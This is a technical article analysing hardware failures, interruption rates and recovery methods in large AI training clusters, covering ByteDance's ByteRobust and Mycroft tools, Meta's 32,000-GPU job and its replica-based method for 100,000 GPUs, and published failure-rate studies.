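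*Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hang caused by a defective GPU. All the processes got stuck on network communication at almost the same moment, and none reported an error. The job failed 10 minutes later, when the communication software timed out. Engineers then ran test training on several servers for more than six hours before the fault reappeared. If the whole job had waited for the diagnosis, this one fault would have taken as much time as about 17 average incidents in the dense run.

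ByteRobust can restart a job without identifying the faulty server. When network traffic has stopped for 10 minutes, it records which part of the program each process is running. Most healthy processes are waiting at the same point, so ByteRobust treats the largest set of matching processes as healthy and checks what the rest have in common. Often they belong to one pipeline group, a line of servers that each hold some of the model's layers and pass results along. A stall in one server soon blocks its neighbours, so the group is easier to identify than the server. ByteRobust removes the whole group and restarts the job.

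In a 9,600-GPU job, a pipeline group has about eight servers, and usually only one or two are faulty. Removing all eight wastes some good machines, but the whole group has only 64 GPUs. Testing them for three days (an illustrative figure) would use 4,608 GPU-hours, which the full job loses in 29 minutes of standing idle. Removing the whole group is therefore worthwhile whenever finding the faulty servers first would keep the job idle for longer than 29 minutes. Engineers spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing one hang by hand. In another case, ByteRobust removed six servers, and it took several days of testing to confirm that two of them had defective GPUs.

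But removing a group can use up the spares. ByteDance's rule gives about five spares for 1,200 servers. Unless ByteDance kept more, the job would have to wait while the system set up the other three replacements from scratch.

ByteRobust resolved 24 of the 49 implicit failures in the two runs by removing servers and the other 25 by undoing code changes, so about half of these failures probably weren't caused by hardware.

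Since October 2024, ByteDance has also traced stalled communication with Mycroft, a tool that Deng, Zhang and colleagues built. Mycroft records how much data each GPU has prepared and sent. When a transfer stalls, the GPU that has made the least progress is the likely source. Mycroft detected 90% of problems within 15 seconds and identified the GPU responsible within 20 seconds in 60% of cases. It covers only the communication software, so ByteDance combines it with tools that detect other problems, such as a process waiting for training data.

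### Time lost while training continues

Slow training can delay a run more than interruptions do. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,079 ByteDance jobs from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They recorded how long each operation took on each GPU, then simulated the same job with every GPU taking equally long. The real run was at least 10% slower than the simulated one in 42.5% of jobs, which is the figure Lablup cites. The worst jobs wasted 45% of their computing resources, so they took about 1.8 times as long as necessary.

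If each step takes 10% longer, the slowdown accounts for 9% of the job's time, three times the share that the dense run lost to interruptions. Jiang and colleagues' measure of effective training time doesn't capture this loss, because they multiply the number of steps by the time each step takes, which includes the slowdown.

Lin and colleagues trace many slowdowns to uneven work rather than faulty servers, with some GPUs handling more layers or longer texts than others. The slowdowns usually affected most steps of a job, and larger jobs were not slowed more. However, only 3.6% of the jobs, about 110, used 5,000 GPUs or more. The simulated job also divides the work perfectly evenly, which may not be possible in a real job, so developers could not recover all of the lost time.

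Bad hardware slows some jobs. In the MegaScale work, about 0.5% of servers were substantially slower than the rest, and some took about 10% longer to do the same calculations. Removing the slow servers improved training efficiency by only about 0.7%. A single fault can slow a job more for a short time. Deng, Shi and colleagues describe a slow PCIe connection in one server that held back a 128-server job for 40 minutes while several teams searched for the cause.

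Network cards that briefly disconnect usually come back after several seconds, but the communication software's default timeout was shorter than that, so the job stopped. Jiang and colleagues recommend a longer timeout, which prevents some interruptions but makes the job wait longer when the connection doesn't come back.

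## Meta's runs on 32,000 and 100,000 GPUs

In January 2026, Meta posted results for training at two and six times the size of the Llama 3 cluster. Salpekar and colleagues report that ordinary synchronous training on about 32,000 GPUs lost 3 to 5% of its time. They calculate that the same method would lose more than half its time on 100,000 GPUs, and they describe a different method that would lose about a fifth. The 32,000-GPU result comes from a long production record, but the 100,000-GPU results depend on an assumed failure rate that is hard to reconcile with that record.

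### 678 interruptions on 32,000 GPUs

The smaller job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, its 32,768 GPUs filled 4,096 servers, so the job stopped about 9.4 times a day, or once every 2.5 hours. Per 1,000 GPUs, it had 0.29 interruptions a day, about 40% below Llama 3's 0.47.

Effective training time was 95 to 97%, so the job lost 43 to 72 minutes a day, or roughly 5 to 8 minutes per interruption. The average per interruption was lower if some of the loss had other causes. One more ordinary interruption per day would have taken up 0.3 to 0.5% of the day.

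Those 5 to 8 minutes have to cover both recovery and rework, so Meta must have saved checkpoints often. If it had saved every half hour, rework alone would have averaged 15 minutes per interruption.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU main memory (HBM3) | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe device | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeout | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bug | 48 | 7.1% |
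| Host maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating system fault | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboot | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical fault or silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switch or cable | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drive | 30 | 4.4% |
| Five smaller causes | 20 | 2.9% |
| Total | 678 | 100% |

Salpekar and colleagues do not say how long a period the table covers, but at 9.4 interruptions a day, it covers about 72 days. They call the job "recurring", so the record may combine several runs.

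The paper attributes 78% of the interruptions to hardware, which requires a broad definition of a hardware failure. The rows that plainly name a hardware fault, including silent data corruption, total 443 interruptions, or 65%. Adding host maintenance and system reboots brings the share to 77%.

GPU memory caused the most interruptions mainly because Meta had reduced other failures. Per GPU, memory interrupted this job about a fifth less often than it had the Llama 3 run, where faulty GPUs were the top cause. Interruptions from faulty GPU computation fell much further, to about an eighth of their earlier rate. Meta credits fixes for particular kinds of failure and a policy of quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs.

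PCIe faults, in contrast, had been negligible in the previous version of the job. This time, some came from a firmware bug that made solid-state drives read-only, and others from GPUs that reported errors on the PCIe connection. Meta's software detected and removed the faulty servers in both cases. A firmware bug can affect every drive of the same model, so such failures may not be independent, but the table has no dates to show whether they clustered.

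### Faults that took days to find

Most of the 678 interruptions needed little work from Meta's staff, but the 37 numerical faults required investigations that each took between several hours and several days. In these cases, a calculation produced NaN, or engineers noticed silent data corruption when they evaluated the model. They eventually traced all 37 faults to seven servers.

Each of the seven servers therefore stopped the job about five times on average. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers identified the server that held these parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tests.

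Like Google, Meta uses deterministic training to find such servers. It runs a small job on one server at a time, fixing the order of the training data and turning off faster calculation methods whose results can vary slightly. A server is suspect if its checkpoint differs from those of the other servers.

The job cannot have stood idle throughout these investigations. A loss of 3 to 5% over 72 days is 52 to 86 hours for all 678 interruptions. Seven investigations of 12 hours each, for example, would alone have taken 84 hours. Engineers probably did most of the diagnosis while training continued on other servers, so the time needed to explain a fault was longer than the delay it caused.

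Seven servers is also fewer than Meta's general estimate would suggest. If one device in a thousand has silent faults, this cluster would have about 33 faulty GPUs. Either the cluster had a lower fault rate than Meta's estimate, or some faulty GPUs never caused an error that anyone noticed.

Hangs were easier to diagnose. Every 5 to 20 seconds, a monitoring tool collects records of communication from all the GPUs. If the job hangs, the tool finds the exchange that is holding up the others, then the GPU in that exchange that failed to join or stopped making progress. The analysis takes less than 5 seconds, even for 32,000 GPUs. Meta tested the tool with about 1,500 artificial failures in jobs on hundreds of GPUs. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a few servers in the rest.

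The same records help engineers find stragglers, because a slow GPU joins each exchange last and spends the least time waiting in it. In *MCCL*, Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026) cite measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. In their own simulation of 16 GPUs, slowing one GPU's network link limited the whole exchange to that link's speed. They propose rerouting the traffic during training, but tested the complete system on only eight GPUs.

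### Why recovery takes ten minutes at 98,000 GPUs

Meta timed each stage of a synchronous restart at several cluster sizes. The largest tests tied up so much hardware that Meta usually could not repeat them, so the exact times are uncertain.

| Stage | Time | Effect of a larger cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate GPUs | up to 5 minutes if the job releases them all, much less with reserved spares | not clear |
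| Set up communication | 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs, about 200 seconds on 98,000 | large increase |
| Start the software, check the servers and load the checkpoint | no figure in the text | little increase |
| Run the first step | up to several minutes, against about 20 seconds for a normal step | erratic |

Communication set-up took about 12 times as long on six times as many GPUs. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* explains why set-up is slow with Nvidia's standard library. Every process has to contact one central server, and at 100,000 processes the last one waits about 100 seconds to connect. Above about 64,000 processes, the server's queue overflows and some connections reset without an error. The library also has to map how the GPUs connect to one another, which took 10 seconds at 48,000 GPUs.

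Meta replaced the central server and rewrote the slowest calculations. On 16,000 GPUs, the time for one part of the set-up fell from 18.5 to 4.1 seconds. On 96,000 GPUs, the standard library took more than 4 minutes, and Meta's version was up to 11 times as fast.

That speed-up seems to conflict with the 200 seconds that Salpekar and colleagues measured, since they also used Meta's version. This is probably because the 11-fold figure covers only the main communication group. Each GPU belongs to about ten groups, and the 200 seconds covers starting all of the connections.

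The slow first step takes about as long as communication set-up, and together they account for more than 6 of the 10 minutes. Reserved spares don't shorten either stage, because every healthy GPU has to repeat both.

### A failure every 18 minutes

Salpekar and colleagues assume 18 minutes between failures on 100,000 GPUs. Subtracting 10 minutes for recovery leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, which gives the 44% effective training time.

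Some more careful assumptions raise the result of this simple subtraction, and others lower it. Failures come at irregular intervals, and some happen while the job is already restarting. The restart then begins again, but the two failures together stop training for less than 20 minutes. The job is training at a given moment only if nothing failed in the previous 10 minutes. If failures are independent, the probability of that is e^(−10/18), or 57%.

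Redoing the work lost since the last checkpoint lowers effective training time further. In Meta's new method, the job saves a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. A synchronous job that saved at that interval would usually fail before the next save, and its effective training time would be about 20%. Saving every five steps would keep it near 55%, before deducting the time spent saving.

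The assumed failure rate has a larger effect on the estimate. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers. It would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes, at the rate Meta recorded on 32,000 GPUs (2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day). An 18-minute gap between interruptions means 80 a day, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers, so each server would have to fail 2.8 times as often as in the smaller job.

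Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the difference. They describe the 18 minutes as an estimate from their studies in one place and as production data in another. A larger cluster has more failures in total, but size alone does not explain why each server would fail more often.

The number may come from Meta's older research clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of jobs on two clusters of A100 GPUs. Jobs using more than 128 GPUs had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day on the 16,000-GPU cluster and 2.34 on the 8,000-GPU cluster. Scaled to 12,500 servers, those rates give a failure every 17.7 minutes and every 49 minutes, almost exactly the two figures for Meta's later clusters.

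The match may be a coincidence, since Salpekar and colleagues do not cite the older study. The older study shows that failure rates can differ by a factor of 2.8 between two clusters with the same hardware, run by the same company. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that jobs on the larger cluster may have put more strain on the GPUs. The larger cluster's rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 over the year. At the upper end, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 6.6 minutes, which is shorter than Meta's recovery time.

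The 18 minutes could also have come from a new cluster with many early failures. According to a talk abstract from @Scale, Meta's engineering conference series, the company trained Llama 4 on 100,000 GPUs, so it had production experience at that size. The abstract mentions a higher probability of failure but gives no rate.

Estimates from outside Meta do not settle the question. Epoch AI's figure of one failure every half hour falls between 18 and 50 minutes, but it is based on Meta's own Llama 3 data. Ferrero and colleagues cite an estimate that network links alone would stop a job on 100,000 GPUs in less than half an hour, assuming that each link fails once in five years. But at the rate Meta saw on 32,000 GPUs, switches and cables would interrupt a 100,000-GPU job only about once every 16 hours.

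### Restarting only one copy of the model

Salpekar and colleagues avoid stopping all 100,000 GPUs for every failure by dividing them into groups, called replicas, that each hold a complete copy of the model. If a server fails, only its replica has to restart while the others continue, much as Google dropped a slice of its TPUs during Gemini 2.5's training.

Meta wrote its own software for exchanging gradients between replicas because the ordinary communication library cannot drop a member midway. CPUs track which replicas are taking part, and GPUs move the data. In tests, the software ran at 93% to 103% of the speed of Nvidia's library. Meta still uses the ordinary library within each replica, so one failed GPU stops that whole replica.

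The remaining replicas detect a failure when an exchange has stalled for 60 seconds, about three normal steps. By then, only some GPUs may have received the complete gradient, so each replica checks all of its own. If they all have the complete gradient, the replica applies it and moves on. Otherwise, it discards the gradients and repeats the step. A replica that falls behind in this way rejoins by the same procedure as one that has restarted.

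Suppose three replicas are about to start step 100 when a restarted replica returns from step 96. It copies the model as it stood after step 99 from the healthy replicas, while they continue with step 100. It has no gradient of its own to contribute, so it sends zeros. The sum is then the same as if it were absent:

g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + 0 = g₁ + g₂ + g₃

All four replicas apply this sum to the same starting parameters, so they finish step 100 with identical models and train step 101 together. The returning replica does not have to repeat steps 97 to 99. It later resumes its own training data where it stopped, so no data is skipped or used twice.

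If copying the model takes longer than one training step, the healthy replicas must wait. Thousands of GPUs therefore copy their parts at once, each from the main memory of a matching server in another replica. The copying uses a separate network and does not slow down training.

Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas. With 12, a failure removes about 8% of the training capacity, and with 20 it removes 5%. Smaller replicas reduce the loss but need more memory per GPU, because each complete model is spread over fewer GPUs. Meta eased the memory demand by moving part of the data to the servers' main memory.

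*SPARe*, by Lee, Chen and colleagues, proposes a different method for clusters of this size. Several groups hold the same pieces of training data, so when a server fails, the other groups can reorder their work to cover the missing piece and avoid a restart.

### One failure on 98,304 GPUs

Meta tested its method once at full scale, on 12 replicas of 8,192 H100 GPUs each, in four buildings. The model had several trillion parameters. With all replicas working, each GPU ran at about 450 TFLOP/s, the same speed as without the method.

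Engineers then shut down one replica. The other 11 needed about three minutes to detect the failure, reorganise and repeat the interrupted step. They continued at full speed per GPU until the twelfth returned, which stalled them for another 100 seconds or so. This delay came partly from the slow first step and partly from waiting for the returning replica to finish copying the model.

The measured stalls thus add up to about 4.7 minutes, although Salpekar and colleagues summarise the total as three. The initial stall lasted three minutes instead of the 1.5 they had expected, because two problems added 45 seconds each. A bug made the replicas reorganise unnecessarily, and a system that prevents sudden changes in power use delayed the restart. Meta had fixed the bug and found a solution to the power problem, but had not repeated the test. With both fixes, the total would be about 3.2 minutes.

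The 80% estimate for effective training time assumes a three-minute stall, followed by seven minutes with 11 of the 12 replicas and then eight minutes with all of them:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The table applies the same calculation to other failure rates and to the stall that Meta measured.

| Time between failures | Synchronous, 10-minute stall | Replicas, 3-minute stall | Replicas, measured 4.7-minute stall |
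|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% | 72% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% | 90% |

If servers failed only as often as in the 32,000-GPU job, ordinary synchronous training would reach 80%. Replicas would then add 10 to 13 percentage points instead of 28 to 36. Using an accurate failure rate would therefore change the estimate about as much as using the new method does.

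The estimate is less sensitive to how long a failed replica takes to return. Salpekar and colleagues assume 10 minutes, the same as for the full cluster, although a group of 8,192 GPUs should reconnect much faster. Cutting this time to 5 minutes would raise the estimate only from 80% to 82%, because a missing replica removes just one-twelfth of the training capacity. Most of the lost time comes from the stalls, when all the GPUs wait.

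With a three-minute stall, one more ordinary failure per day would waste about 3.6 minutes of full-cluster training, or 0.25% of the day. This estimate applies only to failures confined to one replica. The four buildings held three replicas each on average, so losing a building could remove a quarter of the cluster. The software might let the rest of the cluster keep training, but Meta did not test this at full scale. Silent data corruption could still spread to every replica.

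### Model quality tested on 256 GPUs

A job that keeps losing and regaining replicas trains on less data in some steps than in others. Training a full-size model twice to see whether this made the model worse was too expensive, so Meta trained smaller mixture-of-experts models on 256 GPUs. Each used 3 billion parameters per token and trained on 500 billion tokens.

The engineers began removing replicas after 200 billion tokens. They varied how many they removed and for how long, and compared the results with uninterrupted training. In the harshest case, three replicas were missing for 4,000 steps at a time, twice in every 11,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more while replicas were missing, but by the end it was indistinguishable from that of uninterrupted training. Tests on code, reasoning, mathematics and general text gave the same result.

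Lowering the learning rate while replicas were missing reduced the fluctuations. The best rule multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the share of replicas still working. With 11 of 12 replicas working, this lowers it by about 4%.

The harshest test resembles a few long outages more than the failures expected on 100,000 GPUs. At 20 seconds per step, 11,000 steps take about 61 hours. A failure every 18 minutes would cause about 200 interruptions in that time, compared with two in the test. But each would last minutes, while the test's 4,000 steps of outage would take 22 hours. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that results from 256 GPUs may not hold at full size. Training progressed as they expected in their test on 98,304 GPUs, but that test was too short to measure the quality of a finished model.

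## How failure rates change with cluster size

Every projection to 100,000 GPUs assumes that a cluster with twice as many servers fails twice as often. The best test of this assumption is Kokolis and colleagues' study of Meta's two A100 research clusters. It covers 11 months, 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours.

Few of those jobs resembled a large training run. More than 90% fit on a single server, and these small jobs used less than 10% of GPU time. Jobs on 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of jobs but used 12% of GPU time. On the larger cluster, hardware failures hit 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of runtime because large jobs are the most likely to be hit. The affected jobs did not lose all of that time, since a job with checkpoints keeps the work it has saved.

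### Time between failures and the number of servers

Suppose that each server fails r times a day on average, independently of the others. A synchronous job stops whenever any of its N servers fails, so the rates add up, and the mean time between failures is

M = 1/(N × r)

On the larger research cluster, the failure rate r was 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a job on 512 servers (4,096 GPUs) should fail 3.3 times a day, or every 7.2 hours, and a job on 1,024 servers should fail every 3.6 hours.

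The study compares this formula with the observed time between failures for jobs of each size. For the larger cluster, it reports a close match from 4 to 512 servers. Smaller jobs were less predictable, partly because groups of related jobs failed together. The largest jobs in the data used about 4,000 GPUs, so any figures for 16,000 and 131,000 GPUs are extrapolations to jobs about 4 and 32 times larger.

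The formula also works only if the failure rate is steady, but the larger cluster's rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. A driver bug caused many of the failures in late 2023, and a few servers with bad network links pushed the rate up in early summer 2024. At 16,384 GPUs, the lowest rate would mean a failure every 4.7 hours, and the highest would mean one every 40 minutes.

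Some of the change in the failure rate came from better monitoring. In spring 2024, Meta added an automatic check for servers that had lost access to storage, and lost storage access soon became a leading recorded cause of failure. Kokolis and colleagues point out that a new check tends to raise the apparent failure rate because it reveals problems that were probably there before.

### The 7.9-hour and 1.8-hour figures

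Other writers often cite the study's figures of one failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and one every 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384. These figures can't both follow from the same per-GPU failure rate, because sixteen times as many GPUs should cut 7.9 hours to about 30 minutes.

The 7.9-hour figure was observed and comes from the study's chart of jobs by size, while the 1.8-hour figure is a projection. For each published gap, the table shows the equivalent failure rate per server and, for comparison, the gap that the 6.50 rate would give.

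| GPUs | Published gap | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Gap at a rate of 6.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47.7 days, observed | 21 | 154 days |
| 1,024 | 7.9 hours, observed | 24 | 29 hours |
| about 4,000 | around 10 hours, apparently observed | 4.7 | 7.2 hours |
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours, projected | 6.5 | 1.8 hours |
| 131,072 | 0.23 hours, projected | 6.4 | 0.23 hours |

The two projections follow directly from the 6.50 rate. The observed figures for 8 and 1,024 GPUs are fairly consistent with each other, but they imply that servers failed three to four times as often as that rate predicts. Unexpectedly, jobs on 4,000 GPUs ran longer between failures than jobs on 1,024.

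Kokolis and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The 7.9-hour figure may cover more kinds of failure, since the passage around it mentions user programs and system software as well as hardware. The 6.50 figure counts only unresponsive servers and failed jobs in which a critical hardware check raised an alarm. One 1,024-GPU job also restarted 35 times in a loop, but this could explain the gap only if all 1,024-GPU jobs combined had run for about 16 days in 11 months.

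The 7.9-hour figure may also be a simple mistake. The formula reportedly matches the data closely, including for jobs on 128 servers (1,024 GPUs), but 7.9 hours is far from 29. It would fit 4,096 GPUs much better.

The 1.8-hour figure is therefore safer to scale from, even though it is a projection. *TrainMover* compares the 7.9 hours with 2.7 hours for Llama 3, and a reader could conclude that sixteen times the GPUs brings only three times the failures. The 7.9-hour figure also makes OPT's interruption rate look more normal than it was. It equals 3.0 interruptions per 1,000 GPUs per day, above the 1.7 to 1.9 inferred for OPT, while the 6.50 rate equals only 0.81.

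### The projection against Llama 3

Llama 3's training run had an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours on average, compared with the 1.8 hours projected for a cluster of that size. That is 3.8 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, instead of 6.50.

Differences in what counts as a failure do not explain why Llama 3 did better, since Meta's 419 interruptions include software bugs, which the research-cluster rate should mostly exclude. Removing the clear software causes and the unexplained timeouts from Llama 3's count would raise its average time between interruptions to 3.6 hours.

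The newer GPUs may have helped. *TrainMover* cites a study called Aegis in which H100s ran twice as long between failures as A100s. But Meta's smaller research cluster also used A100s, and at its rate of 2.34, a run on 16,384 GPUs would have a failure every 5.0 hours. Llama 3's result lies between the projections from the two A100 clusters, so clusters differ at least as much as chip generations do. A projection from one cluster to another could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

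### Estimating effective training time

Kokolis and colleagues also derive a formula for effective training time. With the symbols used earlier (s for the time to save a checkpoint, T for the interval between checkpoints, R for recovery time and M for the time between failures), it is approximately

effective training time ≈ (1 − (R + T/2)/M) / (1 + s/T)

The numerator removes the recovery and rework caused by failures, and the denominator removes the time spent saving. For small losses, this is the same as subtracting the three losses from 100%. A longer version also accounts for the time a job waits in a queue for servers, at the start and after every interruption. On a shared cluster without reserved spares, this wait can matter as much as the restart.

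The study treats 5 minutes as typical for saving a checkpoint and 5 to 20 minutes as typical for restarting. At the 6.50 rate and the best checkpoint interval, a 4,096-GPU job would save every 66 minutes, and its effective training time would be 85% with a 5-minute restart or 82% with a 20-minute restart. The formula's results were within about 5% of those from a random simulation of the same process, even for a hypothetical 8,000-GPU job.

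The comparison with real training runs tests only whether the formula handles the number of failures and the queueing time correctly. Meta had no reliable record of how long its jobs took to restart or how much work they repeated, so the paper assumed 5 minutes for saving, 5 for restarting, and the best checkpoint interval in both the prediction and the "measured" result. The formula performed fairly well for runs with at least 48 hours of training at the highest priority. Results for real runs were mostly a little below the prediction, because the paper counted every job that ended abnormally as an infrastructure failure. On the larger cluster, results for runs on more than 1,024 GPUs were above the prediction, because those runs waited less than average in the queue.

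The formula shows how much Meta's engineering contributed to the Llama 3 result. The run was interrupted every 3.1 hours. If saving a checkpoint and restarting had each taken 5 minutes, as on the research clusters, its effective training time would have been about 77%, compared with the more than 90% that Meta achieved.

Losses stay constant only if the save time s and the restart time R shrink in proportion to the mean time between failures M, so a cluster ten times as large needs to save and restart in a tenth of the time. Kokolis and colleagues calculate that a run on 100,000 GPUs with the smaller cluster's failure rate would have to restart in about 2 minutes and save a checkpoint about every 2 minutes to reach 90%. Each save could also pause training for no more than about 5 seconds.

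A failed large job can also disrupt other people's work. On Meta's research clusters, a large job usually had high priority, so when it restarted, the scheduler stopped smaller jobs to make room for it. The looping 1,024-GPU job displaced other jobs 548 times. On the larger cluster, these interruptions caused 16% of all the computing lost to hardware failures. A developer avoids this loss if it uses a whole cluster for one run instead of borrowing servers from other teams.

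### Removing servers that fail repeatedly

The formula uses an average failure rate, but a few servers failed far more often than average. A server like this, which engineers call a lemon, passes the routine checks, returns to service and then makes another job fail. Kokolis and colleagues looked for lemons by combining several measures of each server's history, including its number of distinct GPU error codes, its number of repair tickets, how often it had gone out of service, and how many jobs had failed because of it.

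They found 40 lemons, 24 of them on the larger cluster, and were more than 85% accurate overall. Follow-up tests traced 28% of the lemons to faulty GPUs, 21% to the server's main memory and 15% to PCIe connections. The rest had faults in parts such as network cards, power supplies and start-up firmware.

After Meta introduced this method, the share of jobs on 512 or more GPUs that failed fell from 14% to 4%. That is a drop of 10 percentage points, or about 70%, though the study calls it a 10% reduction. The study also claims that finding lemons can improve the completion rate of large jobs by over 30%, which is hard to derive from these numbers. If every job that did not fail finished, the completion rate would have risen from 86% to 96%, an improvement of about 12%.

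A few lemon servers can have a large effect because a large job is very likely to include at least one. The 24 lemons were 1.2% of the larger cluster's servers. If the scheduler chose servers at random, a 512-GPU job, which uses 64 servers, would have a 54% chance of including at least one lemon. A 4,096-GPU job would almost certainly include several.

Users had tried to protect themselves by excluding many servers they distrusted, but their choices did not correlate strongly with actual failures. The operators of the Solar Open cluster had a similar problem, since they also excluded servers mostly on suspicion.

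### All the runs on one scale

The table lists the runs by size. Values marked ≈ are calculated or estimated from published figures, and a dash marks missing data. Rates are unexpected interruptions per 1,000 accelerators per day.

| Run | Accelerators | Dates | Unexpected interruptions | Rate | Effective training time | Time lost per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 3.5 months from March 2022 | ≈15–30 GPU failures | ≈0.37–0.74 | ≈85–92% | ≈2 hours |
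| K2 | 480 | — | almost weekly | ≈0.3 or more | — | ≈2.8 hours of rework, plus recovery |
| Solar Open | 480 | ≈late 2025 | 14 downtimes in 55 days, or 23 terminations in 54 | ≈0.53–0.89 | — | ≈4 hours with a manual restart |
| OPT-175B | 992 | November 2021 to January 2022 | ≈105, of which 35 counted | ≈1.7–1.9 | ≈54–61% | at most ≈5–7 hours |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | three months, dates — | 155 | ≈0.18 | up to 97% | ≈22 minutes |
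| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts | 9,600 | one month, dates — | 94 | ≈0.33 | somewhat below 97% | — |
| ByteDance, MegaScale | over 10,000 | several weeks, dates — | over 100 | ≈0.36–0.48 | over 90% | up to ≈25 minutes |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 54 days, by July 2024 | 419 | ≈0.47 | over 90% | at most ≈17 minutes |
| Meta's later job | about 32,000 | ≈72 days, dates — | 678 | ≈0.29 | 95–97% | ≈5–8 minutes |
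| Meta's projection | 100,000 | not a run | one every 18 minutes | ≈0.80 | 44% | 10 minutes |
| Gemini Ultra | — | by 2023 | — | — | 97% | — |
| Gemini 2.5 | — | by 2025 | several an hour | — | 93%, or ≈89% counting only new steps | tens of seconds in routine cases |

For the MegaScale row, Jiang and colleagues also mention 12,288 GPUs, but only for a measurement of training speed. If the production run was the same size, its rate would be about 0.29 to 0.39.

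In these records, the failure rate per accelerator does not rise with cluster size. Excluding OPT and the 100,000-GPU projection, the rates range from about 0.2 to 0.9, although the largest cluster has 85 times as many accelerators as the smallest. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had one of the lowest rates. The records are too uneven to test whether total failures grow in exact proportion to the number of accelerators.

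The time lost per interruption, by contrast, falls from hours on a few hundred GPUs to minutes on 10,000 or more, and large runs could not have worked if they had still lost hours each time.

### What explains the differences

Automation is the clearest real cause of faster recovery. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a large training service that ran on 1,688 to 2,144 newly introduced accelerators from March to early August 2025. Average recovery time fell from 2.52 hours in the first month to 0.37 in the second and 0.16 in the fifth. Software automatically handled 12% of hardware failures in the first month, 85% in the second, and about 94% later. The cluster's size hardly changed, so it cannot explain why recovery became 16 times as fast.

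*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares two training runs a month apart and shows that saving habits also affected how much work was lost. Developers usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand, and the earlier run lost a lot of progress each time it went back to an old checkpoint. The later run, which trained a 123-billion-parameter model, lost less because the team saved checkpoints more often and made sure that a job saved its current state before a planned stop.

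Hardware age probably matters, but its effect can rarely be separated from that of other improvements in the records. On the platform described in *SIGMA*, the longest time a job ran without failing rose from 24 hours in March to 80 hours in July, though it fell back to 26 hours in May. Engineers were also improving fault detection over that period, and a maximum depends partly on luck. Meta's interruption rate dropped by about 40% between Llama 3 and the 32,000-GPU job, which could reflect more mature hardware, quicker removal of bad GPUs, or both.

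Ready spares shorten recovery but don't change how often hardware fails. They save the most time when a run would otherwise have to wait in a queue or for a repair. On the platform with new accelerators, the average time to notice a server that needed repair also fell from 27 hours in the first month to about half an hour in the last. An operator that notices a broken server sooner can repair it sooner, and so needs fewer spares.

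The rates also differ because developers counted different events. OPT's rate includes automatic restarts that Meta's team only inferred, BLOOM's covers only GPU failures, and the two later ByteDance rates exclude restarts on the same servers.

Effective training time has the same problem. The values for OPT and BLOOM are calculated from the amount of arithmetic, so they count slow training as lost time, whereas the 95 to 97% for Meta's 32,000-GPU job does not. Kokolis and colleagues count queueing time but leave out failures in the user's own code. Different definitions may therefore account for a difference of a few percentage points between two rows, but the gap between OPT and the later runs is too large for definitions alone to explain.

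Averages also don't show how much the length of stops varies. Wan and colleagues report that unproductive time stayed within 50 minutes in both 9,600-GPU runs. This limit can only apply to a single incident or a short window, since a 3% loss over three months is about 65 hours. If it applies to single incidents, ByteDance's longest stops were little more than twice as long as the average.

### Can a million GPUs train together?

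Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs, even with millions of GPUs. Meta, however, estimates that synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs would lose more than half its time to failures. Both start from similar failure rates.

The argument is based on Llama 3's failure rate, at which a million GPUs would have a failure every 3 minutes, and on an assumed save time of 2.43 seconds. Its formula includes only the time spent saving checkpoints and redoing lost work. At the best checkpoint interval, these together take up a fraction √(2s/M) of training time, where s is the time per save and M is the mean time between failures. The loss rises from 2.1% on Llama 3's cluster to about 16% on a million GPUs training the same model and saving every 30 seconds.

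Epoch AI places the limit on cluster size at about 70 million GPUs, where failures would occur as often as the system can save a checkpoint. This limit is very generous, since the more exact model in Epoch AI's appendix leaves only 37% of the time for useful work at that size.

Faster saving raises the limit further. Each GPU could copy its 4 gigabytes of state to four other GPUs instead of writing it to storage. At 50 gigabytes per second, this takes 0.32 seconds and raises the limit to about 560 million GPUs. For a million GPUs, the calculated loss falls from 16% to 6%.

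Copies in memory are lost if all the machines holding them fail together. Epoch AI puts the chance of losing both of two copies at one in 533 for 1,000 GPUs over 60 days. Its formula and inputs give about one in 32,000, so the published figure seems to overstate the risk by a factor of 60. Either way, a third or fourth copy makes the risk from independent failures negligible.

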